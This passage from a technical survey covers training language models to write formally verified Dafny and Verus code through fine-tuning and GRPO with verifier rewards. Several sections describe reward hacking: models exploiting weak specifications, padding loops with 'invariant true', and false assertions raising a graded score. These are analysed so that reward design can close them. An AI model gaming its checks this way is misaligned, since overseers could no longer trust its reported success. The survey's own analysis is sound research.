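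SAFE also used failed proofs as training data. When the model eventually proved a function, SAFE paired earlier failed proofs of that function with the correct one, which produced 10,486 repair examples. The model learned to write the correct proof when given the failed proof and Verus's error message.

On an earlier version of VerusBench with 139 tasks, the first-attempt success rate of DeepSeekCoder rose from 9.35% to 43.17%. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, ended slightly higher, rising from 3.60% to 46.04%. DeepSeekCoder made most of its gain early, reaching 32.37% after the first round and 42.45% after the second. The repair examples helped when the model had more attempts. With ten proofs and ten repairs of each, it solved 70.50% of the tasks, compared with 59.71% with 100 fresh proofs, nearly the same number of attempts.

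*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses a loop that never changes the model's parameters. The model is Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger than a small model. In each round, it translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the translations that pass go into a pool. The next round's prompts include random examples from this pool, so the model has better examples to follow each time. If a translation compiles but doesn't verify, the model tries to repair it. When a repair succeeds, the failed drafts go into the pool with their correction, as examples of how to fix errors.

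The loop translated 247 of 562 Dafny programs and collected 102 repair sequences. Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the model on verified code generation, with 256 attempts per task. Its success rate rose from 11.8% to 32.9% on a Verus version of HumanEval, and from 26.9% to 65.7% on a Verus version of MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. The pool of examples alone raised the rates to 27.1% and 59.1%, and repairing answers during the test added the rest.

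The pool also helped small models that were not used to build it. On HumanEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 11.8% to 18.8%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 14.1% to 27.1%. Putting verified examples in the prompt is therefore worth trying before any fine-tuning, and the same examples can serve as training data later.

SAFE and AlphaVerus both work through a fixed set of programs, and eventually only those the model can't do are left. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, add a step that writes new specifications. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, starting from 274 specifications that AlphaVerus had translated from Dafny.

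In each round, the model being trained, called the solver, makes ten attempts at every specification, and Verus checks them. The success rate determines a difficulty label:

- easy: at least 80%
- medium: at least 20% but below 80%
- hard: above zero but below 20%
- impossible: no successes

A second model, the proposer, receives twelve labeled specifications as examples and writes a new one of a requested difficulty. The solver then trains on at most one verified answer per specification, restarting from the original parameters each time. Failed attempts never become training text and only lower the success rate, which affects the difficulty label.

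The trained solver passed 25.25% of MBPP tasks on the first attempt, compared with 10.99% for the same loop without new specifications. On HumanEval the figures were 16.18% and 10.99%. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every answer, whether or not Verus verified it, the MBPP result fell to 11.31%, so the new problems helped very little without the verifier.

Wilf and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. The solver reached 21.0% when it trained on 1,000 new specifications in one round and 42.3% when the 1,000 were spread over five. This test used the 274 starting specifications, so it measures progress on familiar tasks.

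The difficulty labels gave the proposer only loose control over difficulty. The solver passed 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Removing the labels lowered the MBPP result to 23.03%, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Duplicates, trivial programs and leakage

A model that invents programs starts to repeat itself, and repeats itself more as it improves. In VeruSyn's first round, 34% of the programs that the model invented from instructions alone were duplicates. In the second round, 78% were, while the share of distinct programs that passed verification rose from 24% to 84%. VeruSyn finds duplicates with SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and stops a round when 95% of the latest 500 programs are duplicates. Wilf and colleagues reduced repetition by constantly changing the examples in the proposer's prompt,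 which raised the share of unique specifications from 29.3% to 45.3%.

Even after such filtering, many programs are probably redundant as training data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* varied the amount of synthetic data and found that results on VerusBench had mostly leveled off once training used 5% to 10% of the 6.9 million programs. Anyone short of computing time could start with a sample of that size.

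Trivial programs are easier to find. For annotation repair, a program is trivial if it still passes the verifier after its annotations are removed, because a model has nothing to learn from repairing it. Aggarwal and colleagues used this test to cut DafnyBench from 782 programs to 562 before translating them. A program can also be trivial because its specification is too weak. Chen and colleagues found that mixing unfiltered specifications into the last round lowered first-attempt success from 43.17% to 30.22%.

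Leakage occurs when training data contains test tasks or tasks very similar to them, which makes the test score too high. VeruSyn guards against this on real systems by taking its training and test tasks from separate projects. This is stricter than the random split First and Ringer used for Baldur. VerusBench offers less protection because 23 of its 150 programs come from the Verus tutorial, and VeruSyn's training data includes about 1.1 million programs modeled on that tutorial.

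Many test sets also come from the same few collections of exercises. MBPP is the source of DafnySynthesis, more than half of VerusBench and some of SAFE's training programs. Chen and colleagues used only MBPP's training portion, but a project that combines several datasets could easily train on the Dafny version of a task and test on the Verus version. Comparing the program texts wouldn't reveal this overlap, so comparing the original problems is safer.

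Splitting programs into several exercises can also leak test answers into the training set. If the palindrome program's "code from specification" exercise is in the training set and its annotation exercise is in the test set, the model has already seen the invariants it must supply. To prevent this, researchers have to divide the programs into training and test sets before splitting them into exercises.

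New test programs prevent contamination only if the problems they solve are also new. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation* describes a pipeline that made 76 Dafny programs from the first 200 problems on LeetCode, a programming-practice site. No model can have been trained on those exact programs before their release, but ATLAS also draws on LeetCode, so a model trained on ATLAS data may already have been trained on some of the same problems.

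Wilf and colleagues also deliberately ran their loop on the test tasks, using MBPP's specifications, and reached 36.78%, against 25.25% when the model had not practiced on them. The model saw no human solutions in either case. The higher number is relevant to someone with a fixed list of functions to verify, but it doesn't predict performance on new functions.

### What imitation cannot teach

For an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

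loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | task, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. The verifier decides which answers get into the training set, but its verdict plays no part in this formula. In the Find program, for instance, invariant I2 says that every element before position i differs from x. A model could equally write that no element before position i equals x, and the proof would still go through. Yet the loss is higher for a model that prefers this wording, because the example uses the other one. Nor does the formula treat a missing invariant as a failed proof.

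Correct proofs of the same function can differ greatly. In one VeruSAGE-Bench task, a function removes an element from a sorted list. The human proof reasons about sets of elements, while the VeruSyn model found a shorter proof that reasons only about sequences. Training on the human proof would have made the model less likely to produce the shorter one.

Fine-tuning a model on reference proofs can replace methods that already work for it. Ma and colleagues found that this made one strong model worse. Poorly matched data can also harm a weaker model. Training Qwen2.5-Coder on SAFE's small programs lowered its success rate on real systems from 10% to 6%.

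The examples are also limited to tasks that the person or model writing them could solve. In all three loops, a task that never yields a correct proof contributes no correct answer to learn from, and VeruSyn's agent logs contain only tasks that Claude solved. More attempts or a stronger teacher can extend this limit, but the model can imitate a new kind of proof only after a person or model has produced one.

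A model also makes mistakes that its examples don't cover. If every example shows an error-free proof, the model gets no practice continuing after a mistake. SAFE's repair examples help with this, but their errors come from earlier versions of the model, and the newest version may make different ones. Re:Form and Ma et al. use reinforcement learning, which instead trains the model on its own current attempts, including failed ones.

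Wilf and colleagues say they chose fine-tuning over GRPO because GRPO also learns from failures, and Verus can reject a correct program whose annotations are too weak. GRPO could push the model away from such a program, while fine-tuning on accepted answers only leaves it out of the training data.

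## Reinforcement learning with the verifier as judge

Reinforcement learning can use a failed proof even without a correct one to pair it with. All the projects below use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same task, or a close variant.

### One training step

Suppose the task is annotation repair on Find, so the model has to supply the two missing invariants. A training step then has four parts:

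1. The model writes K answers, say K = 8. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier checks each answer, and an integrity audit confirms that the specification is unchanged and that the answer contains no escape hatch. An answer that passes both gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
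4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower that of answers with a negative one.

The advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Rare successes are therefore weighted more heavily in training, as are rare failures in a group that mostly succeeds.

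Older methods train a second network to predict the reward, then compare each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO only needs the average reward for a group of answers to the same task. In practice, a training step covers many tasks, each with its own group.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model writes correct code but leaves out an invariant, the update also makes the correct code less likely. This risk led Wilf and colleagues to avoid GRPO. The effect is smaller when other answers in the group contain the same code, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the updates to whatever all the answers share roughly cancel.

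### The clipped objective

For each task, GRPO tries to maximize

J = (1/K) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β D

ρᵢ = P_new(answerᵢ | task) / P_old(answerᵢ | task)

P_old is the probability the model gave the answer when writing it, and P_new is the probability after the updates so far. The ratio ρᵢ starts at 1. Raising ρᵢ raises J if Aᵢ is positive and lowers J if Aᵢ is negative, so the update makes the answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

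Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model by replacing any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, if an accepted answer's ratio has reached 1.5, the minimum is 1.2Aᵢ, and raising the ratio further does not increase the objective. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.5 because of updates from other tasks, the minimum is 0.5Aᵢ, and the update can still raise the ratio. For a rejected answer, lowering the ratio stops improving the objective once the ratio is below 0.8.

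The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ma and colleagues used a β of 0.02.

This version has one ratio for each whole answer. Many implementations instead compute a ratio for every token, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) does, and clip each ratio separately.

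### Why a pass-or-fail reward often teaches nothing

If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the drift penalty is then left in J, and the model learns nothing about the task from these answers.

Let p be the chance that one answer passes. If the answers are independent, all K pass with probability p^K and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that helps, is therefore

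1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Chance that one answer passes | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% |

With eight answers per task and a 1% success rate, 92 of every 100 groups are wasted because every answer fails. Sampling more answers helps only slowly, since it takes 69 per task for half the groups to contain both correct and incorrect answers.

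These figures are for a single task, and applying the formula to a benchmark's average success rate can overstate the share of mixed groups. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 50% but none of its groups are mixed. The formula applied to the average gives an upper limit on the share of mixed groups, because the formula is concave and any spread in difficulty therefore lowers the share.

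This may explain a result from Ma and colleagues. Their 35-billion-parameter model started at 66.1% on DafnyBench code generation. At that rate, with K = 8, up to 96% of groups could have contained both passes and failures. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised the model's score only to 71.0%, while a graded reward for partial proofs raised it to 93.5% with all other settings the same. Ma and colleagues attribute the small gain from the pass-or-fail reward to groups in which every attempt fails. If they are right, the failures must be concentrated in tasks that the model almost never solves. On annotation repair, the model started at 67.4% and reached 75.2% with the pass-or-fail reward, nearly as high as the 76.7% it reached with the graded one.

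### Getting more mixed groups

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model described below wrote Dafny specifications and annotations that verified in 2.3% of cases before fine-tuning and 48.0% after. At those rates, with four answers per task, at most 9% of groups would contain both passing and failing answers before fine-tuning, and at most 87% after.

A model that already often succeeds may not need this step. Fine-tuning Ma and colleagues' model on DafnyBench's own solutions cut its code generation rate from 66.1% to 53.2%.

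Another remedy is to drop groups whose rewards are all equal and sample more tasks until the batch is full. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, calls this dynamic sampling. It keeps the updates from shrinking when most groups contribute nothing, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. At a 1% success rate and K = 8, it takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 answers, to find one group with both correct and incorrect answers.

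Avoiding hopeless tasks from the start takes less compute. Before training, the model can attempt each task several times, and the tasks it solves sometimes but not always go into the training set. The ideal success rate is 50%, but with K = 8, any rate between 10% and 90% produces a group with both successes and failures more than half the time. A task that the model solves 5% of the time will show no success in eight attempts about two times out of three, so it makes sense to set aside tasks with no successes and retry them when the model has improved.

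A low starting rate doesn't always keep a model from improving. Tan's first GRPO run in Dafny improved from 2.2%, though the model did this partly by exploiting weak specifications.

### Re:Form

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first projects to use GRPO with a program verifier. The journal version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Yan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write specifications for finished code. The model receives only a Dafny implementation and returns it with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants added. For Find, it would have to write Q1 to Q3 as well as I1 and I2. (The prompt in the appendix describes the preconditions and postconditions as given, but the rewards make sense only if the model writes them.) The model writes its output without first reasoning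 in words.

Most of the training programs began as Python functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into Dafny, added specifications and corrected the result until Dafny accepted it. Yan and colleagues released about 17,500 programs as the Veri-Code dataset, although the paper mentions 20,000. They used 3,000 for fine-tuning (5,000 according to the appendix) and another 4,500 for reinforcement learning, and kept 512 for testing.

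Because the model writes the specification, passing the verifier isn't enough, so Yan and colleagues also compare each specification with the one Claude wrote, which serves as the reference. The new specification has to pass two checks:

reference precondition ⇒ new precondition

reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

Dafny can prove that the new specification allows every input the reference allows, and that it guarantees at least as much about the result on those inputs, so nobody has to read the specifications.

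In an example from the appendix, a method starts with a number k, subtracts 1 n times, and returns the result. The reference requires n > 0 and k > n, and guarantees only that the result is at least 0. The model's version requires n ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0, and guarantees that the result is exactly k − n. It passes the first check because any n and k that meet the reference's requirements also meet the model's. It passes the second because k − n is positive whenever k > n. The model's specification is better because it determines the result and covers more inputs. If a model left Q3 out of Find's specification, the second check would fail, because Q1 and Q2 don't imply Q3.

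The comparison can't replace verification. A postcondition of "false" would pass the second check, since a false statement implies anything, but Dafny would reject it for any method that can return.

Yan and colleagues tried two main kinds of reward. One gave credit for correct syntax and for passing the verifier, and the other also gave credit for passing the comparison. The table gives first-attempt results on the 512 test programs. In each cell, the first number is the percentage that verified, and the second is the percentage whose specification was at least as strong as the reference.

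| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Then trained on syntax and verification | Then trained on comparison as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.6 / 0.0 | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 2.3 / 0.2 | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 14 billion | 2.5 / 0.4 | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Fine-tuning improved specification strength more than reinforcement learning did. For the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning added 26.4 points and reinforcement learning with the comparison then added 18.1. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning to write Dafny at all, because the share of that model's programs with valid syntax rose from 6.6% to 88.7%. The smallest model's gains are harder to divide between the two methods, since its reinforcement learning started from a version trained to imitate a larger model.

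The verification column alone would rank the models incorrectly. When only syntax and verification were rewarded, the smallest model verified about as many programs as the largest, but only about a fifth of its specifications were as strong as Claude's. Rewarding specification strength made verification harder but produced better specifications at every model size.

#### DafnyComp

The 512 test programs resemble the training data, so Yan and colleagues also built a harder test called DafnyComp. They took functions from LeetCode problems with one input, one output and fairly complicated control flow. Claude combined these into longer programs in which one function's output becomes another's input. The pipeline tested the Python versions, translated them into Dafny piece by piece, and kept only the programs that verified.

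Specifications for such programs have to fit together. If one function requires a positive number and another supplies its input, the second function's postcondition must guarantee that the number is positive. A specification that is adequate for a function on its own can make the whole program fail verification.

On 300 of these programs, the 14-billion-parameter model verified 8.3% after fine-tuning and 14.0% after reinforcement learning, or about 25 and 42 programs. Claude, which had generated the training data, verified 2.7% on a single attempt, and the other commercial models verified almost none. All of these models are old, and the test may favor Yan's model somewhat because its training data came from a similar pipeline. Comparing the 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative because both versions had the same fine-tuning. Reinforcement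 learning helped on programs with an unfamiliar structure, but the model still failed on six out of seven.

#### New answers or better odds

Reinforcement learning could produce such gains just by raising the frequency of good answers that the fine-tuned model could already write. To test this, Yan and colleagues collected 128 answers per program from the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model and combined all their postconditions. They counted a postcondition from the reinforcement-trained model as new only if Dafny couldn't derive it from that combination, so rewordings didn't count. For about 8% of the programs, at least one of the reinforcement-trained model's 128 answers contained a new postcondition. In one case, a new postcondition specified exactly how a method scales each number in a list, which none of the fine-tuned model's answers had done.

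The share was over 17% in a variant trained without credit for passing the verifier. That variant also had no entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping many different continuations likely. The bonus did increase how often at least one of many attempts had a specification as strong as the reference. Without it, the trained model couldn't beat the fine-tuned model's 16-attempt result on this measure. But with the bonus, training collapsed after roughly 100 steps, and about 80% of the answers continued past the end of the program, compared with 1% after fine-tuning. Someone who needs only one answer per task can probably leave the bonus out, since first-attempt results were slightly better when both it and the drift penalty were removed.

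### Tests and a linter as the judge

Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, which are about the same size as the smallest models in Re:Form. The feedback came from unit tests and Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for style problems and likely mistakes. The paper's full title refers to this as "verification feedback", but neither source proves anything about inputs that the tests leave out.

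They used GRPO and GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens. To save memory, they trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. A reward that combined tests with Ruff worked best, raising first-attempt success on MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, by up to 13 percentage points. When the reward came from Ruff alone, the models tended to write shorter programs, which contain fewer style errors but aren't reliably more correct.

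So reinforcement learning can work at about a billion parameters, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. *Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, a work-in-progress paper, reports that pass-or-fail test rewards are often too sparse to train models of up to 1.5 billion parameters reliably. Its problems come from APPS+ and are probably harder for such models than MBPP exercises, so the two findings are compatible. Neither finding shows that a model this small can learn to write proofs. The 0.5-billion-parameter model in Re:Form is better evidence for that, but it was first fine-tuned on verified programs.

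### What a run costs

Fine-tuning takes far less computing time than reinforcement learning. The table gives the computing time for some of the runs in *Re:Form*, which used A800 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Training | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, any size | 8 | Under 40 minutes | Under 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 billion | 16 | 11 hours | 176 |
| Reinforcement learning, 3 billion | 32 | 20 hours | 640 |
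| Reinforcement learning, 14 billion | 64 | 36 hours | 2,304 |

The fine-tuning figure covers one run and excludes the search for good settings and the cost of having Claude write the data. Even so, it makes sense to get as much as possible from fine-tuning before paying for reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues used 8 GPUs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 32 A100s for the 35-billion-parameter model. A step on DafnyBench took the larger model about an hour, or 32 GPU-hours, so 100 steps would take about 3,200 GPU-hours. They updated all the parameters. LoRA would need less memory, but Skopin and Kotelnikov tested it only on much smaller models and without proofs.

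The number of verifier calls depends on whether the model can use the verifier while it works. In Re:Form, each answer is a single program that Dafny checks at the end. In Ma and colleagues' setup, the model can call the verifier on each of up to 20 turns per attempt. A training step with 32 tasks and eight attempts per task can therefore need more than 5,000 calls. If every call ran to the 30-second limit for Dafny, they would take 43 hours one after another, or about 40 minutes on 64 parallel processes. Most calls finish much sooner, and a cache avoids repeating the check when the model submits the same program again. The estimate still helps in deciding how many processor cores to rent along with the GPUs.

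Ma and colleagues count a time-out as a failure, so a correct but slow proof gets the same reward as a wrong one. This can be useful, since people who maintain the program will also want proofs that check quickly. But on an overloaded machine, the same proof may pass on one run and time out on the next, which adds random errors to the rewards. Running the known-good programs at full load before training will show whether the time limit is too short. The verifier's version should also stay fixed, because a new release can reject proofs that the old one accepted.

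Ma and colleagues first let their models reason at length before each action, then turned this off because the reasoning used up tokens that the program needed. Attempts became shorter, and more of them passed verification. The token limit was 4,096 for the smaller models and between 8,192 and 12,288 for the largest, so the result may not hold for a model with a higher limit.

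## Rewards that give credit for partial proofs

A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that is one invariant short of a proof and to one that doesn't compile. A graded reward can rank them. The hard part is deciding what counts as progress, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including changes that prove nothing. One project from 2026 measures progress by counting the obligations that the verifier couldn't prove, and another from the same year compares the model's invariants with those in a known proof.

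### The obligation ratio

Ma and colleagues sort proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions (which must hold wherever the program calls a method), safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Before any attempt at a task, they count how many obligations it has in each category. After an attempt, they count the failures that the verifier reports. If category c has N_c obligations and e_c failures, the share proved is

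r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

The obligation ratio is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Suppose the task is to write Find from its specification, and the totals are three postconditions and two safety checks. The model writes a correct search loop but leaves out I2, so Q3 fails and everything else passes. The ratio is then

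Ω = (1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.78

(This counts Q3 once, although Dafny can report it separately at each return point.) A pass-or-fail reward would be 0. A program that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations, so Ma and colleagues explicitly set its ratio to 0.

The weights differ because the two tasks train different skills. In code generation, the postconditions state what the new program must do. In annotation repair, the code is already correct, so a failed postcondition comes from a missing or wrong invariant. With equal weights, a program with empty invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

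An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, while a complete proof gets a bonus of 2, so it scores between 2 and 3. Penalties put answers that cheat below both ranges. An attempt that never submits anything gets −1.5. Without that penalty, the share of such attempts grew over the first twenty training steps, since most early submissions scored near zero.

GRPO then compares these scores within a group, so partial credit has most of its effect when no attempt in the group passes. If eight attempts all fail, four scoring 0.33 and four scoring 0.67, the lower four get an advantage of −1 and the higher four get +1. If one of the higher four instead completes its proof and scores 3, its advantage is 2.60, while the other three get −0.15 and the lower four get −0.54.

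The same score worked badly when a second network predicted the reward, as in older methods. That network learned to predict the large penalties and mostly missed the smaller differences in obligation ratio. The training reward rose, but the success rate on held-out tasks fell.

### Why the totals are fixed in advance

If a reward measured the share of an attempt's own obligations that were proved, a model could raise its score by adding trivial ones. For example, it could add the line "invariant true" to a loop ten times. Each copy creates two trivial obligations, one to show that the invariant holds on entry and one to show that each pass preserves it. A program with none of its three postconditions proved would then have 20 of its 23 obligations proved.

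Ma and colleagues avoid this by taking the totals from the task. For code generation, they count the obligations in the specification alone. For annotation repair, they count the obligations that remain unproved when the correct program has no annotations. Adding "invariant true" to an attempt changes neither the total nor the number of failures, so it doesn't raise the reward.

A logged attempt at annotation repair shows how the score changes between submissions. The method uses a running count and a flag to report whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model's first submission included the false claim that the count never exceeds 1, and it scored 0.33. The second replaced that claim with an invariant linking the flag to the count, and scored 0.67. The third added two assertions after the loop and scored 1.0, though Dafny still rejected the program. The fourth added the missing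 fact that the part of the array before i is the whole array once i equals its length. Dafny accepted this version, which scored 3.0.

An attempt receives the score of its best submission, so stopping after the second one would have earned 0.67. Ma and colleagues chose not to give credit for each turn because that teaches the model to pad its attempts with useless turns.

The third score is less reliable than it looks, because Dafny assumes an assertion for the rest of the method even if it failed the check. One of the new assertions was close to the postcondition, so the postcondition passed, and the failure moved to an assertion that the fixed totals didn't include. Here the failed assertion helped locate the missing fact, but asserting something false at the end of a method could raise the ratio in the same way without any progress. The bonus limits the harm, because such an attempt can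 score at most 1. Ma and colleagues found that the training reward and the held-out success rate rose together, so such attempts probably weren't common.

### Hidden probes

For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also test whether the model's annotations establish the intermediate facts in a reference proof. They take each annotation from that proof, insert it into the model's program at its original place as an assertion, and run the verifier to check whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. They call these assertions hidden probes and never show them to the model.

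In Find, the reference annotations are I1 and I2. If the model writes only I1, the probe for I2 fails. If the model writes that no element before position i equals x, the probe passes, because this is equivalent to I2.

A probe has to be an assertion. If I2 went into the loop as an invariant, the verifier would assume it at the start of each pass and could use that assumption to prove I2 at the end, even if the model had written nothing about earlier elements. Ma and colleagues tested probes both ways on programs with deliberately empty invariants. Most probes passed as invariants, and only about a third as many passed as assertions.

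They also discard probes that hold without any annotations, which removes about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench. Most of DafnyBench's repair tasks then have no probes, so their score depends on the program's remaining obligations and the bonus. Code generation has no probes because the task comes without a reference implementation or proof.

A correct proof that uses different facts than the reference does may fail some probes. It still gets the bonus and scores at least 2, so the model doesn't have to copy the reference.

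### Gains from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters

The table gives the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks that each model verified before and after training with the graded reward. The largest model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and the others use all of theirs.

| Parameters | Annotation repair | Gain | Code generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10.5 → 22.6 | 12.1 | 13.9 → 27.0 | 13.1 |
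| 4 billion | 26.6 → 51.6 | 25.0 | 43.4 → 52.5 | 9.1 |
| 8 billion | 38.7 → 53.2 | 14.5 | 43.4 → 53.3 | 9.9 |
| 14 billion | 36.3 → 51.6 | 15.3 | 41.8 → 50.0 | 8.2 |
| 35 billion | 67.4 → 76.7 | 9.3 | 66.1 → 93.5 | 27.4 |

Each held-out set has fewer than 130 tasks, so the three middle models' scores are too close to rank. According to Ma and colleagues, these models write correct invariants but use up their 20 turns before completing the proof. If so, more turns might help them more than additional parameters would.

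The jump between 14 and 35 billion parameters reflects more than size. The largest model belongs to a newer generation (Qwen3.6 instead of Qwen3), and it made eight attempts per task instead of four, with two to three times the token limit. The smaller models took much less compute to train. Each needed a day or two on one machine with 8 GPUs, compared with about a week on 32 GPUs for the largest. For annotation repair on small functions, the 4-billion-parameter model seems to offer the best results for the compute it needs.

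### Graded or pass-or-fail

To find out how much the reward itself contributes, Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench in three ways.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at both tasks. The training examples were finished proofs written in a single turn, while the test gave the model up to 20 turns to check and revise its work. Fine-tuning on logs of successful repairs, as VeruSyn did, might work better.

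The two reinforcement learning runs used the same settings and number of steps. On code generation, the run with the graded reward verified 28 more of the 124 held-out tasks than the other run, far too large a difference to be due to chance. Each run also used a second model, trained with that run's reward to write annotations. These second models can't explain the gap, because the graded run reached 88.7% without one.

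On annotation repair, the difference is two tasks out of 129. The starting rates were nearly the same for repair and code generation, so they don't explain why the graded reward helped only with code generation. A more likely explanation is that this reward adds less information beyond pass or fail in repair. Most repair tasks have no probes, and a short program may have only one or two obligations left to prove. If it has one, the ratio is either 0 or 1, as with a pass-or-fail reward. In code generation, failed attempts range from wrong code to correct code that lacks one invariant, and these can receive different ratios.

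Another possible reason is that the repair model seems to have learned mainly to keep revising, which a pass-or-fail reward can also teach because the model reads the same error messages during its attempts under either reward. Between the first and last quarters of the repair run, the share of held-out attempts that passed on the first submission fell from 46.8% to 42.9%. Submissions per attempt rose from 2.40 to 2.72, and recoveries after a failed first submission rose from 42.9% to 47.2%. In code generation, by contrast, first-submission successes rose from 52.8% to 66.9%.

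Partial credit may well matter more for repair on SWE-Proof, where the 35-billion-parameter model started with a pass rate of 3.1%. At that rate, at most 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures. However, Ma and colleagues compared the rewards only on DafnyBench, so we don't know how much the model would have improved on SWE-Proof with a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit isn't always enough, since the smaller models received it and still failed on these tasks.

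### Stating a counterexample before the repair

An error such as "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body" identifies the failed obligation but doesn't show how it fails. A counterexample shows how by giving concrete values that satisfy everything the verifier may assume but make the claim false. For Find without I2, one counterexample is the array [7, 7] with x = 7 and i = 1.

The counterexamples that Verus gets from its solver, Z3, are hard to use. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in an array. Verus turned it into 7,083 lines of solver input, for which Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log containing an array of 1,681 mostly unspecified elements. ExVerus instead has a language model write a small solver query about the program's own variables. For this function, the query produced the array [−1, −1] with i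 = 1 and a maximum so far of 0. If the error concerns an invariant, ExVerus then checks the values by putting them into a copy of the loop body, turning the invariants into assertions before and after it, and running Verus on the result.

In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) train a model to produce counterexamples without querying a solver. Their system, TopoVerus, is a version of QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Given a failed Verus proof and the error, it writes a counterexample, then a repair plan, then a corrected program. No tool checks the counterexample. The model gets credit for it only if the final program does well, so training can reinforce a wrong counterexample that comes before a good repair.

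### Invariants in order of dependence

A failed proof often lacks several invariants at once, and some counterexamples make sense only after others have been fixed. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a binary search that finds where a target belongs in a sorted array. The loop narrows a range between two positions, low and high, and has five invariants:

```
B1  1 <= length <= 10000
B2  0 <= low <= length
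B3  -1 <= high <= length - 1
B4  every element before position low is less than the target
B5  every element after position high is greater than the target
```

B1 repeats a precondition so that the proof can use it inside the loop. B2 and B3 depend on B1, because they keep low and high within the array. B4 and B5 depend on those bounds. TopoVerus stores these relations as a graph with an arrow from each invariant to those that depend on it.

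Suppose the model writes B5 so that it wrongly covers the element at position high. If B1 to B3 are also missing, several things fail together. In the example, the model's counterexample had high = 2 in an array of length 3 but identified the element at position 1 as the cause, which the faulty invariant doesn't cover. With B1 to B4 in place, the counterexample was the array [1, 3, 5] with a target of 5 and both low and high at 2. The faulty B5 requires the last element to be greater than 5, but it equals 5. Excluding position high from B5 fixes the error.

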